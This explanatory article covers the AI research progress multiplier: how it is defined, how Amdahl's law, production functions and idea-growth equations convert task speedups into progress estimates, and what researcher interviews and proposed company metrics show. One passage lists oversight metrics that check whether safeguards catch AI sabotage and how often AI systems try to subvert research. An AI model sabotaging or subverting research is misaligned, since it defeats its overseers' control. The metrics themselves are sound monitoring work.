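# The AI research progress multiplier and how it is estimated

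## What the progress multiplier measures

The AI research progress multiplier measures how much AI systems speed up the improvement of AI. A multiplier of 1 means they make no difference. A multiplier of 2 means that a company using AI in its research improves its AI as much in one year as it would have in two years without that help. The multiplier matters most at the few companies that train the most capable models, because their engineers use the current model to help write code for the next one.

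Nobody can observe the multiplier directly, because it compares what a company achieved with what it would have achieved without AI. Every published figure is therefore an estimate or a guess, and the figures often differ because people use the same name for different quantities.

### Compute and software

AI systems improve because developers use more computing power ("compute") to train and run them, and because they learn to get more capability out of the same compute. The second kind of improvement is software progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes it as reducing the training compute needed for a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Many authors call it algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI considers that name a bit of a misnomer.

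In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. Other estimates they collect include gains of 3x a year for pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text) and 3.5x or 10x a year for the whole training process. Meanwhile, the compute used for training has grown 4x to 5x a year since 2010.

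METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, multiplies the two kinds of progress to get "effective compute". If a new model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. METR acknowledges that "the same performance" is hard to measure, because no single benchmark fairly compares models of very different ability.

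The progress multiplier covers only software. Developers can use a better algorithm in training almost immediately, but a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity, so any loop in which AI improves AI should appear earlier in software than in hardware.

### The test: weeks without AI for one week with it

The usual definition of the AI research progress multiplier comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about the coming years of AI development published in April 2025. The multiplier is the number of weeks the leading AI company would need, without using AI in its software research, to make the same software progress it makes in one week with AI. The comparison assumes that the company doesn't add a significant amount of compute in either case. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5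 in early 2026, which means that one week of research with AI produces as much software progress as a week and a half without it.

The count includes everything that research involves, including thinking, typing and waiting. Much of the waiting is for experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas rather than to train the released model or serve users. An experiment that needs three days on the available chips still takes three days to run, even if its code was written faster.

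Kokotajlo and Lifland qualify the definition in ways they admit are inelegant. The company without AI may still use models in what they call a "static role", for instance to generate training data or as the subjects of experiments, since it would otherwise have little to study. It may not let them choose, prioritise or implement experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland also project how the company's staff numbers would have grown if nobody had automated any research, and use that workforce in the comparison. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing engineers, because the human-only team would shrink while the AI stayed the same.

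The baseline also needs a date. Kokotajlo and Lifland's wording excludes only AI from after 2024, so help from older chatbots is part of the baseline and doesn't raise the multiplier. A companion paper, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), reports Jurkovic's guess that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 made software progress 3–30% faster than it would have been without them. If that guess is right, a company running at 1.5 times its no-AI pace would have a multiplier between 1.15 and 1.46 against the 2024 baseline.

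Even the AI 2027 team has used different baseline dates. By its own account, the figures displayed beside the scenario left out AI from after 2023, while in a survey the team asked about AI from after 2022. The team preferred a recent baseline because people find it easier to compare their work with the recent past than with a time before any AI help. However, a casual reader will take the figure for a comparison with no AI at all.

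### Five quantities that people confuse

Even a true claim that AI makes researchers "four times faster" can be weak evidence of the multiplier's size, because converting one to the other takes several steps, and each step usually lowers the number. The figures below are for a hypothetical lab where AI helps only with writing code.

| Quantity | What it compares | Invented laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
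| Task speedup | Time a person needs for a task without AI, divided by the time with it | 4 |
| Labour multiplier | Workforce that would do the same work without AI, divided by the actual workforce | 1.6 |
| Growth in research effort | Combined input of people, AI labour and experiment compute, with AI and without | 1.26 |
| Progress multiplier | Pace of software progress, with AI and without | 1.2 |
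| Speedup of overall progress | Pace of capability gains from software and compute together, with AI and without | 1.1 |

A coding job that used to take an engineer eight hours now takes two, including the time to brief the AI and check its work. That gives the task speedup of 4. But coding fills only half of a forty-hour week. In the other twenty hours the staff read results, argue about them and decide what to try next, and the AI does nothing for that half. The old week's work now takes five hours of coding and twenty hours of everything else, 25 in all, so each person does the work of 1.6. (This is Amdahl's law, the rule that the part left alone limits the gain from speeding up the rest.)

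The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same tasks, which they don't. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. In one of its examples, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. If that takes one hour instead of twenty by hand, the speedup on the task is 20. But if the researcher would never have spent twenty hours on a dashboard, AI has not saved nineteen hours of research.

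The laboratory now has 1.6 times as much labour but no more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a single aggregate of human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute. If labour and experiment compute count equally in that aggregate, 1.6 times the labour with the same chips gives about 1.26 times the research effort. The equal weighting is an assumption for this example, and the drop from 1.6 could be much larger or smaller, depending on how well extra labour can substitute for chips.

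Research effort also grows for reasons unrelated to AI help. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at frontier companies grew 2x to 3x a year in the early 2020s, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year. Doubling research effort by hiring does not give a laboratory a multiplier of 2, because it could have hired the same people without AI. The multiplier should include only the growth in effort that would disappear if the AI were taken away.

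Adding more effort at one time also rarely increases progress in proportion, because teams duplicate each other's work and the additional experiments tend to be ones that nobody thought worth running before. In the example, about 25% more effort produces 20% more software progress per month, so the progress multiplier is 1.2.

Real forecasts also expect overall progress to speed up less than coding or researchers' productivity does. Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might, after compute bottlenecks, speed up software progress by 15%. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine coding becoming about 100 times faster and guess that the multiplier would be only 5.

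Specialists also mix these quantities up. Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI 2027 surveyed a handful of researchers, most of them at frontier companies, about how much AI assistance was then multiplying software progress. It judged from their other answers that at least two respondents had not understood the difference between a gain in labour and a gain in overall research progress. It also suspected that researchers in general underestimate how much smaller the second gain is than the first. Both errors raise the reported multiplier, and in such a small sample two confused answers can move the median.

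The numbers shrink in this example because the hypothetical AI only carries out work that people have chosen. They need not shrink if an AI contributes research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and reading their results correctly. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe an AI that has superb judgement about experiments but can't help implement them. If implementation takes half of the researchers' time, a simple time budget would cap the gain at a factor of 2. But if the AI picks experiments that are three times as valuable, the same staff with the same chips make three times the progress, so time saved is a poor guide to the value of this kind of help.

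### From software progress to overall progress

The last conversion in the table is simple enough to show in full. The AI 2027 authors assume that about half of AI progress comes from software and half from growing compute. Suppose, then, that in an ordinary year more compute doubles effective compute and better software doubles it again. That makes two doublings. With a progress multiplier of m, software contributes m doublings in the year where it used to contribute one. Compute still contributes one, since AI has not sped it up. The year brings m + 1 doublings in place of 2, so overall progress runs faster by a factor of

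(m + 1) / 2

For the hypothetical laboratory, where m is 1.2, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1.1. The overall speedup is 1.25 for a multiplier of 1.5, 2 for a multiplier of 3, and 5.5 for a multiplier of 10.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post about the scenario, uses a slightly different conversion, in which tenfold software progress gives fivefold overall progress. It holds the amount of compute constant, which removes the half of usual progress that comes from compute growth and leaves m/2. The two conversions give similar results at a multiplier of 10. At 1.2, the earlier conversion gives a speedup, while this one gives a slowdown to 0.6 times the ordinary pace.

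The fifty-fifty split is a rough assumption, and Lifland later raised the software share to 55%. If the software share is s and the multiplier is m, the overall speedup is 1 + s(m − 1). The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect suggest a range for s. If software efficiency triples each year while training compute grows 4x to 5x, software accounts for 41–44% of the growth in effective compute. If software efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, the share is about 60%. Across this range, the overall speedup varies little for a multiplier of 1.5, from 1.2 to 1.31, but for a multiplier of 10 it varies from 4.7 to 6.6.

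All these versions assume that AI does not affect how fast compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which it does, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. The progress multiplier excludes any gain from these extra chips, since it holds compute equal by definition.

### A faster pace and a continuing acceleration

A constant multiplier above 1 raises the pace of progress once but does not make progress keep getting faster. Suppose software efficiency would triple every year without AI, which means doubling every 7.6 months. A constant multiplier of 1.5 would shorten the doubling time to about five months, and it would stay there in later years.

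For progress to keep accelerating from this cause, the multiplier itself has to keep rising. If it rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and then to 2, the doubling time in the same example falls from 6.3 months to 5.0 and then to 3.8. The multiplier might rise simply because the company buys more chips to run more AI. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only when AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Forethought, a research organisation, considers it plausible that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress could keep accelerating in this way even with hardware held constant.

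A high multiplier does not cancel diminishing returns, because it is a ratio of the automated project's rate of progress to the rate human researchers would achieve. AI 2027 gives an example in which the compute needed to train a GPT-4-class model halves every year under human research. If the multiplier jumps to 100, the compute needed halves every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, the automated project hits the same limits after 18 to 37 days. The multiplier could still be 100 at that point even if the compute needed were barely falling, since human researchers would be making almost no progress either.

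### What depends on the number

Forecasts of advanced AI are sensitive to the multiplier because today's systems speed up the development of more capable ones, which will speed up research further. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, predicts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did, in significant part because it assumes smaller speedups before that point. A programming error in the earlier forecast also shows this sensitivity. Lifland and Jurkovic intended their simulation to raise the multiplier gradually from its present level to that of a fully automated coder. In an example that runs from 1.1 to 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. They estimate that the error shifted their median date by about nine months.

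A company that promises stricter safeguards once its models speed up AI research by some factor has to specify which speedup it means, and against which baseline. In the invented laboratory, engineers already write code four times as fast, while AI as a whole advances only 10% faster. The laboratory would already meet a threshold of "twice as fast" if the threshold referred to coding tasks, but would need a progress multiplier of 3 if it referred to overall progress.

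## Theory: how a faster part speeds up the whole

The previous section applied Amdahl's law to one working week. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, but it applies to any work in which some steps speed up and others don't. To get from Amdahl's law to the progress multiplier, forecasters add a production function, which combines labour with experiment compute, and an equation for how research effort turns into better software.

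### Amdahl's law

Suppose a piece of research takes time T, and coding takes up a share f of it. AI makes the coding s times faster and changes nothing else. Coding now takes fT/s, while everything else still takes (1 − f)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speedup:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes 40% of the time and AI makes it four times faster, the whole job takes 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of its original time, so the overall speedup S is 1/0.7, or 1.43. If coding took no time, the other 60% would remain, and S would be 1/0.6, or 1.67. The fourfold speedup therefore raises S by 0.43, and all later improvements in coding can add at most another 0.24.

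The overall speedup is even more limited when the faster part takes up a small share of the time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which generating a candidate design takes 20% of the time. Making that step 20 times faster makes the whole process 1.235 times as fast, and making it infinitely fast would raise that only to 1.25. The paper also warns that the formula requires steps to happen one after another, which isn't how real workflows run. People can write the next experiment while the last one runs, so faster coding may save no time.

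Using AI for more of the work raises the limit. If AI made 80% of the job, instead of 40%, four times faster, S would be 2.5 and the limit would be 5. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same formula but divides work into routine and novel subtasks. In its model, AI agents do the routine subtasks, like the processors in Amdahl's law, and people do the novel ones. If a quarter of a project is novel, no number of agents can make it more than four times faster.

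The formula extends to any number of tasks. Each task's share of the original time is divided by its speedup, and the overall speedup is the inverse of the sum. Suppose coding (40% of the time) gets four times faster, reading and analysis (30%) get 1.5 times faster, and the remaining 30% stays the same. The new time is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 of the original, which is an overall speedup of 1.67. The weighted average of the three speedups is 2.35. Averaging task speedups this way overstates the gain, at least if the mix of tasks stays the same.

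### Labour and chips

A company can't turn saved working hours into chips, so Amdahl's law for a person's week doesn't settle how fast the company's research goes. Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, which gives the output for each combination of inputs. The usual choice in this literature is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

R = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

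R is research effort, L is labour and E is experiment compute, all measured relative to their starting levels. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Researchers who are short of chips might run smaller experiments, or check their code more carefully before a long run. The more such options they have, the higher σ is.

The weight *a* is labour's share. Near the starting point, 1% more labour raises research effort by *a*%. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, *a* is also the share of the budget that goes to labour. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so 0.4 is roughly the right size for *a*.

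With a at 0.4 and compute fixed, suppose AI multiplies all labour, and not only coding, by some factor:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 4 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.96 | 21.2 | None |
| 1 | 1.74 | 6.3 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and fourfold labour gives (0.4 × 2 + 0.6)² = 1.96. At an elasticity of 1, the function becomes L^a × E^(1 − a), the Cobb-Douglas form, and the result is 4^0.4 = 1.74. When neither input can replace the other, the scarcer one sets the level of effort, so extra labour doesn't raise it without more capacity to run experiments.

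The 1.43 in the third row matches the result from Amdahl's law because, at an elasticity of 0.5, the function becomes 1/(0.4/4 + 0.6). This is Amdahl's formula with labour's share in place of coding's share of the time. Anyone who applies Amdahl's law to labour and chips is therefore assuming an elasticity of 0.5, perhaps without realising it.

The choice of elasticity matters more when the gain in labour is larger. If labour increases fourfold, effort rises by a factor of 1.43 to 1.96 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. If labour increases a hundredfold, the range is 1.66 to 21. This is why people who roughly agree about today's multiplier can disagree widely about the multiplier of a fully automated laboratory.

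The height of the ceiling also matters more than its existence. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which ρ is −0.2 (an elasticity of 0.83) and research effort can never rise more than about 32-fold with compute fixed. A laboratory on that curve would need roughly a thousand times its present labour to increase research effort tenfold. The 32-fold ceiling implies equal weights for labour and compute. If labour's weight were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the ceiling would fall to 13-fold.

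*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity from data on four AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Many forecasters instead assume the Cobb-Douglas form. According to Kwa (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that research speed could be roughly labour speed to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. A company with a fixed supply of chips would then have to make its researchers 3.5 times faster to double its research speed, or 5.7 times faster if labour's exponent were 0.4.

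### Faster workers and more workers

The CES example treats labour as a single quantity, but AI can add to it by making each worker faster or by adding workers who run in parallel, and these don't speed up research equally. A researcher who works four times faster finishes a chain of steps (write the code, find the bug, fix it, read the result) in a quarter of the time. Four researchers at the old speed can't divide that chain as efficiently, because some will repeat each other's work and each has to learn what the others have found.

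The standard adjustment raises the number of parallel workers to a power λ below 1. Forecasters use values of about 0.4 to 0.6, and the AI Futures Model uses about 0.5 for coding. At 0.5, having four times as many workers has the same effect as making them twice as fast, and having a hundred times as many has the same effect as making them ten times as fast. In the running example with an elasticity of 1 and λ of 0.5, making workers four times as fast multiplies research effort by 4^0.4, or 1.74, while having four times as many multiplies it by 2^0.4, or 1.32.

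*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives some support for a penalty of this kind. It cites a meta-analysis of research in general that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding inputs, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent for human scientists may not carry over to copies of one AI model.

A company can also run fewer AI agents at higher speed, which it can't do with human researchers. Suppose it could run either 900 agents at human speed or 30 agents at 30 times human speed. If the exponent on the number of agents is 0.5, the 900 slower agents give a 30-fold gain in speed, while the 30 faster ones give a gain of 30 × √30, or about 164-fold. Both options provide the same number of agent-hours at human speed, so that total is a poor input to the production function.

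With a fixed exponent, though, enough extra workers can bring about any pace of progress, however small λ is. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

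Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw research inputs or the "parallelization technology" for dividing the work and combining the results. Examples of this technology include an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project. The tools available at any moment limit how many workers can be useful, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

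He identifies two sources of the cap in AI research. First, training runs contain computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but only something like faster chips would shorten each one. Second, researchers have to make plans that don't overlap and learn from each other's results. AI agents have an advantage here, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs immediately. But copies of one model also tend to share the same biases and may all pursue the same poor idea.

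Hardly anyone has measured where the cap lies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much they achieve in a set time. Until someone does this at scale, an exponent of 0.5 is a convenient assumption for small increases in headcount but a much weaker one for a millionfold increase.

### From research effort to software progress

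More research effort doesn't produce a fixed amount of progress, because past discoveries change how hard the next ones are to make. The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard equation for this in 1995, to describe the growth of productivity in whole economies. In the form that Erdil and colleagues use, it is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI means software efficiency, and the left side is its growth rate. R is research effort, and θ is a scale constant. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β if effort stays the same. The exponent λ again represents the weaker return to effort that a company adds all at once. If R already includes a discount for parallel labour, λ should not apply the full discount again.

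The progress multiplier follows from this equation. Take two companies with the same software, one with AI help and one without. They face the same A, so the term for harder ideas cancels, and the ratio of their growth rates is

multiplier = (effort with AI / effort without AI)^λ

In the hypothetical laboratory of the previous section, 1.26 times the effort gave a multiplier of 1.2, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.8.

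The multiplier can stay constant while the gain in the pace of software progress fades. Suppose that without AI, a company's research effort triples every year through hiring and new chips, and its software efficiency also triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues use these two rates in their calibration. The example sets λ and β both to 1, which fits these rates. AI then multiplies effort by 1.74, once. The table shows the company's pace of software progress afterwards, relative to its old pace, both if effort keeps tripling every year after the jump and if it stops growing.

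| Time since AI arrived | Pace if effort keeps tripling yearly | Pace if effort stops growing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 6 months | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1 year | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| 2 years | 1.05 | 0.36 |

The faster company reaches harder problems sooner, which slows it down. If effort keeps tripling, the company ends up with software 1.74 times as efficient as it would otherwise have had, a lead of about six months that it keeps but doesn't extend. If effort stops growing, the company falls below its old pace in less than five months. Smaller values of λ and β, say 0.5 each, would give a smaller initial jump (1.32) and a slower fade, but the same final lead.

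The multiplier stays at 1.74 throughout the two years, even though progress speeds up at first and then slows to close to its normal pace. The previous section's example, in which a constant multiplier of 1.5 held the doubling time at five months, assumed that people alone could keep up their usual pace from any starting level. Under Jones's equation, they can do so only if their effort grows faster too.

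To stay 74% above its old pace permanently, the company would need to grow its research effort about 6.8-fold a year instead of threefold. More capable AI might supply that growth, and the acceleration would sustain itself if AI supplied enough. Erdil and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort. In the long run, this ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so in this example it is 1.

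The equation is hard to fit to data. Researchers have to decide what counts as effort, and if they count only people, they will credit those people with progress that came from more experiment compute. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort improves the fit significantly over a model in which effort has no effect. They don't conclude that effort is useless, but the estimates of λ and β that forecasters borrow from this literature are very uncertain, even before anyone applies them to AI researchers.

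AI can also run out of things to improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up work on one algorithm and progress then stalls. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI helps with only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so this route can at most double software efficiency. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the computer's work instead of the researcher's. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses the chip at 50% efficiency can improve by a factor of 2 at most.

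### The reorganisation objection

The strongest objection to this arithmetic is that it keeps the shares of work fixed. A team that could write code four times faster wouldn't divide its week the same way. It might build five versions of an idea and compare them instead of spending a day arguing about which one to build. The fact that the team used to spend time arguing doesn't mean the arguing was necessary. Computer scientists had a similar debate about Amdahl's law. In 1988, John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

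Kwa, a researcher at METR who presents the note as his own opinion, works out how much this could matter. In his model a researcher has a fixed number of hours, divides them between coding and other work, and moves them to wherever they add the most. A CES function combines the two kinds of output. The σ in it is therefore the elasticity between coding and other work, and has nothing to do with chips. If coding used to take a share f of the time and becomes s times faster, the researcher's total output rises by

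U = (f × s^(σ − 1) + (1 − f))^(1/(σ − 1))

For the usual example, with f at 0.4 and s at 4, the results are:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Share of time on coding afterwards | Rise in output | Limit if coding took no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14% | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.56 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.74 | None |
| 2 | 73% | 2.20 | None |

Amdahl's figure appears at an elasticity of 0, where every unit of research needs the same amount of code and of everything else as before. With labour and chips, it appeared at an elasticity of 0.5. The elasticities differ because a researcher can spend saved coding hours on other work, but a company can't immediately convert saved labour into experiment compute.

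If researchers reorganise well, then, Amdahl's law gives the smallest gain in their output, not the largest. The weighted average of the speedups, which overstated the gain when the mix of tasks stayed the same, is exactly right at an elasticity of 2. Companies could roughly estimate their own elasticity by recording how their researchers spend their time. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* illustrates how researchers shift time away from coding when the elasticity is below 1 and towards it when the elasticity is above 1.

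Kwa calls the assumption that people move their hours to wherever research gains most somewhat dubious. A researcher may write more code with AI because it can be fun. His colleagues also generate plenty of code that, like the dashboard in the previous section, they would never have written by hand. In the time records, this extra coding looks like time moved to where it helps research most.

The usual reply to the objection is that the remaining steps still set a limit at any given time. Researchers must still wait for training runs to finish and for decisions that only the research lead can make. New ways of working also take time to develop, as in Trammell's factory, where better tools might eventually allow a rebuild that today's engineers could not manage. I see no real conflict between the objection and the reply over the coming months, when most of the old workflow will still be in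 place. Over several years, a ceiling calculated from today's time shares is much less informative.

Reorganising the staff's week also makes less difference when compute is fixed, because the company still has the same chips. In the table, the researcher's output rises by a factor of 1.43 to 2.20. If labour has a share of 0.4 in research effort and the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 1, research effort rises by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.37.

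The same dispute arose over the AI 2027 scenario, whose later stages have very large multipliers. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a blog post from April 2025, used the law to argue against those speedups. If any necessary step stays slow, the whole can't become hundreds of times faster. Defenders of the scenario replied that its most advanced AI researchers can, by definition, do every part of the job many times faster than people, so no step is left at human speed. The post's author later accepted having partly misread what AI 2027 meant by a "superhuman AI researcher", but still found the largest speedups hard to believe. If AI does take over every task, human working time is no longer part of the formula, and the limit has to come from experiments and the chips that run them.

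## Interviews and task lists: what AI research work consists of

A forecaster using Amdahl's law has to know what share of research work AI can speed up. The examples so far assumed that coding takes 40% or 50% of the time. Several groups have looked for better figures by asking AI researchers how they spend their time, or by listing the tasks and judging each one separately.

### The research cycle

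Suppose a researcher wants to reduce the computation a language model needs by changing its attention mechanism, the part that relates each word in a text to the others. "Sparse" attention skips most of those comparisons. The researcher first chooses this question over others. Judgement limits this step more than time does. Nobody can check the choice until the project is over, and even then nobody knows what a different question would have yielded.

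The researcher then designs an experiment, such as training two small models that differ only in their attention mechanism. A colleague can quickly check whether the comparison is fair. It is much harder to check whether a result from a small model holds for a large one, because that takes a large training run. Compute therefore limits what researchers can find out at this stage too.

Writing the code takes human time, or did until recently. Automated tests catch many mistakes, though code can run without errors and still implement the wrong idea. Next the job goes to a cluster of chips, where compute is the limit. Someone has to find room for the job, spread it over many machines and watch for failures. A crash is easy to see, but it's harder to tell whether a strange result comes from a faulty machine or from the idea.

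Debugging takes human time and several short runs. If the bug produces an error message, the researcher can easily check a fix by seeing whether the message goes away. If the program reports no error but the results are wrong, the researcher may not know there is a bug.

Analysing the results mostly takes judgement. The same numbers can fit several explanations, and often only another experiment can distinguish them. The choice of what to do next is as hard to check as the original choice of question.

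People move back and forth between these steps. A bug in the attention code, for example, starts a small cycle of guessing at causes and running tests to rule them out. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month at an AI company as a set of nested loops. One big training run takes most of the compute, and the teams share the rest, each doing about one small run a week. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments. If the chips are already busy, faster coding can help only by making the experiments better or making them use less compute.

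### What researchers expected in 2024

Kokotajlo and Lifland took their picture of the cycle from Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, a study published by Epoch AI. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers for an hour each. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories, and the others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up.

Owen sorted the researchers' work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communication and studying other people's work. He split the first four into eight smaller tasks and used the interviews to judge how easily AI could take over each one. Writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs looked easier to automate than high-level planning and analysis. He classed detailed planning, making code efficient and organising runs across many machines as "unclear".

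All eight participants expected AI to take over implementation, such as coding and debugging, before planning or analysis. They disagreed about how much it would take over within five years. Two expected agents to write and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could cover half or more of their own work. Two expected only modest help, and one participant called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four expected better assistants but little full automation.

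They also disagreed about how much successful automation would help. Owen showed them two test tasks: adding sparse attention to an existing model and measuring the result, and fixing a bug in code that runs on graphics chips. One researcher said that an agent able to run well-defined experiments like the first would automate 60% of their own time. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", because such implementation is simple and the bugs that matter don't produce error messages. This disagreement matters more for the multiplier than the one about dates, because it would remain even once AI can do the task.

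That point may already have come. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding, but that GPT-6, OpenAI's latest model, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. The optimists of 2024 were therefore closer to the truth about coding. How much research time this automation saves is still in dispute.

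### Newer interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the largest newer set of interviews. In August and September 2025, they spoke to 25 researchers, eleven of them current or former staff of frontier companies. Seventeen described the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles.

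One participant argued that a model that is really good at coding is already almost very good at AI research. If so, AI will be able to do the steps that depend on judgement soon after coding, and Owen's "harder" tasks won't hold research back for long. Academics in the sample were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. In the newsletter issue *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considers the engineering ready for automation, but expects AI to replace researchers' creative ideas only if current scaling trends continue.

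Field and colleagues' sample probably leans towards people who take automated research seriously. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 accepted. Seven of the 25 came from literature searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with five researchers about a hypothetical future in which AI does all the research.

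### What companies could measure

Interviews show what researchers believe about their work, but a company could record much of that work directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics. Four concern oversight: whether safeguards catch deliberate sabotage, how models behave in misalignment tests, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. The other ten relate to how much of the research AI does or how fast the research goes.

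| Metric | What it could reveal | Why it might mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI scores on research tests | Whether AI could do parts of the work | Most tests cover software engineering with clear goals |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything on the same task | Results depend on the tasks and the participants' skill |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | The pace of software progress | It doesn't show what caused the gain |
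| Staff surveys | Where staff feel faster | Self-reports are subjective |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI influences training runs and compute budgets | The decisions may be poor |
| Researchers' time use | Whether hours move from coding to directing and checking AI | Time isn't output, and software misses thinking away from the screen |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people do the same research | Hiring also follows funding |
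| Division of compute | Whether more chips go to the company's own AI agents | Market demand also changes the split |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether spending moves from salaries to chips | Bigger training runs also raise it |
| What AI may do without approval | How far the company lets AI act alone | Practice may differ from the rules |

Of these, the compute needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to the progress multiplier, since it tracks software progress directly. To get the multiplier, a company would still have to estimate how fast that compute would have fallen without AI.

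Chan and colleagues also warn that AI could do most of the research while one task still done by humans, such as setting the research direction, limits overall progress. The metrics would then show high automation even though progress had not sped up. Automating that last task could speed up research dramatically but hardly change the metrics.

### Where task lists go wrong

A longer list of tasks gives more detail about what AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US government's database of occupations, lists over sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, and even accurate ratings would be hard to turn into a multiplier.

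One difficulty is that the tasks depend on each other. One of Owen's interviewees said that writing new code yourself, and keeping track of the decisions it involves, is part of doing good research. Someone who hands over the coding might save six hours of writing but lose two during analysis, because they don't know exactly what the program did. Another interviewee asked what a researcher should conclude when an agent tests a new architecture and reports failure. The architecture may be bad, or the agent may have made a mistake. Finding out takes time, which a task list would probably count under debugging or analysis instead of coding.

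A task's share of researchers' time can also differ from its share of the value, as in the earlier example of an AI with superb judgement about experiments. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed that planning is extremely important, but their descriptions suggest that it takes little time. *Pseudocode for the model*, notes for a simulation of AI research, shows how this can happen. Each simulated experiment has separate times for experiment design, software design, programming, running and analysis, and AI directly speeds up all of them except running. Research taste instead improves the choice of experiment. A team with a taste of 3 draws three possible experiments at random and does the best one, and the choice takes no time.

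As a simplification, suppose an experiment's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A team that picks experiments at random gets an average value of 5, while a team that picks the best of every three gets 7.5. The second team makes 50% more progress per experiment in the same working hours.

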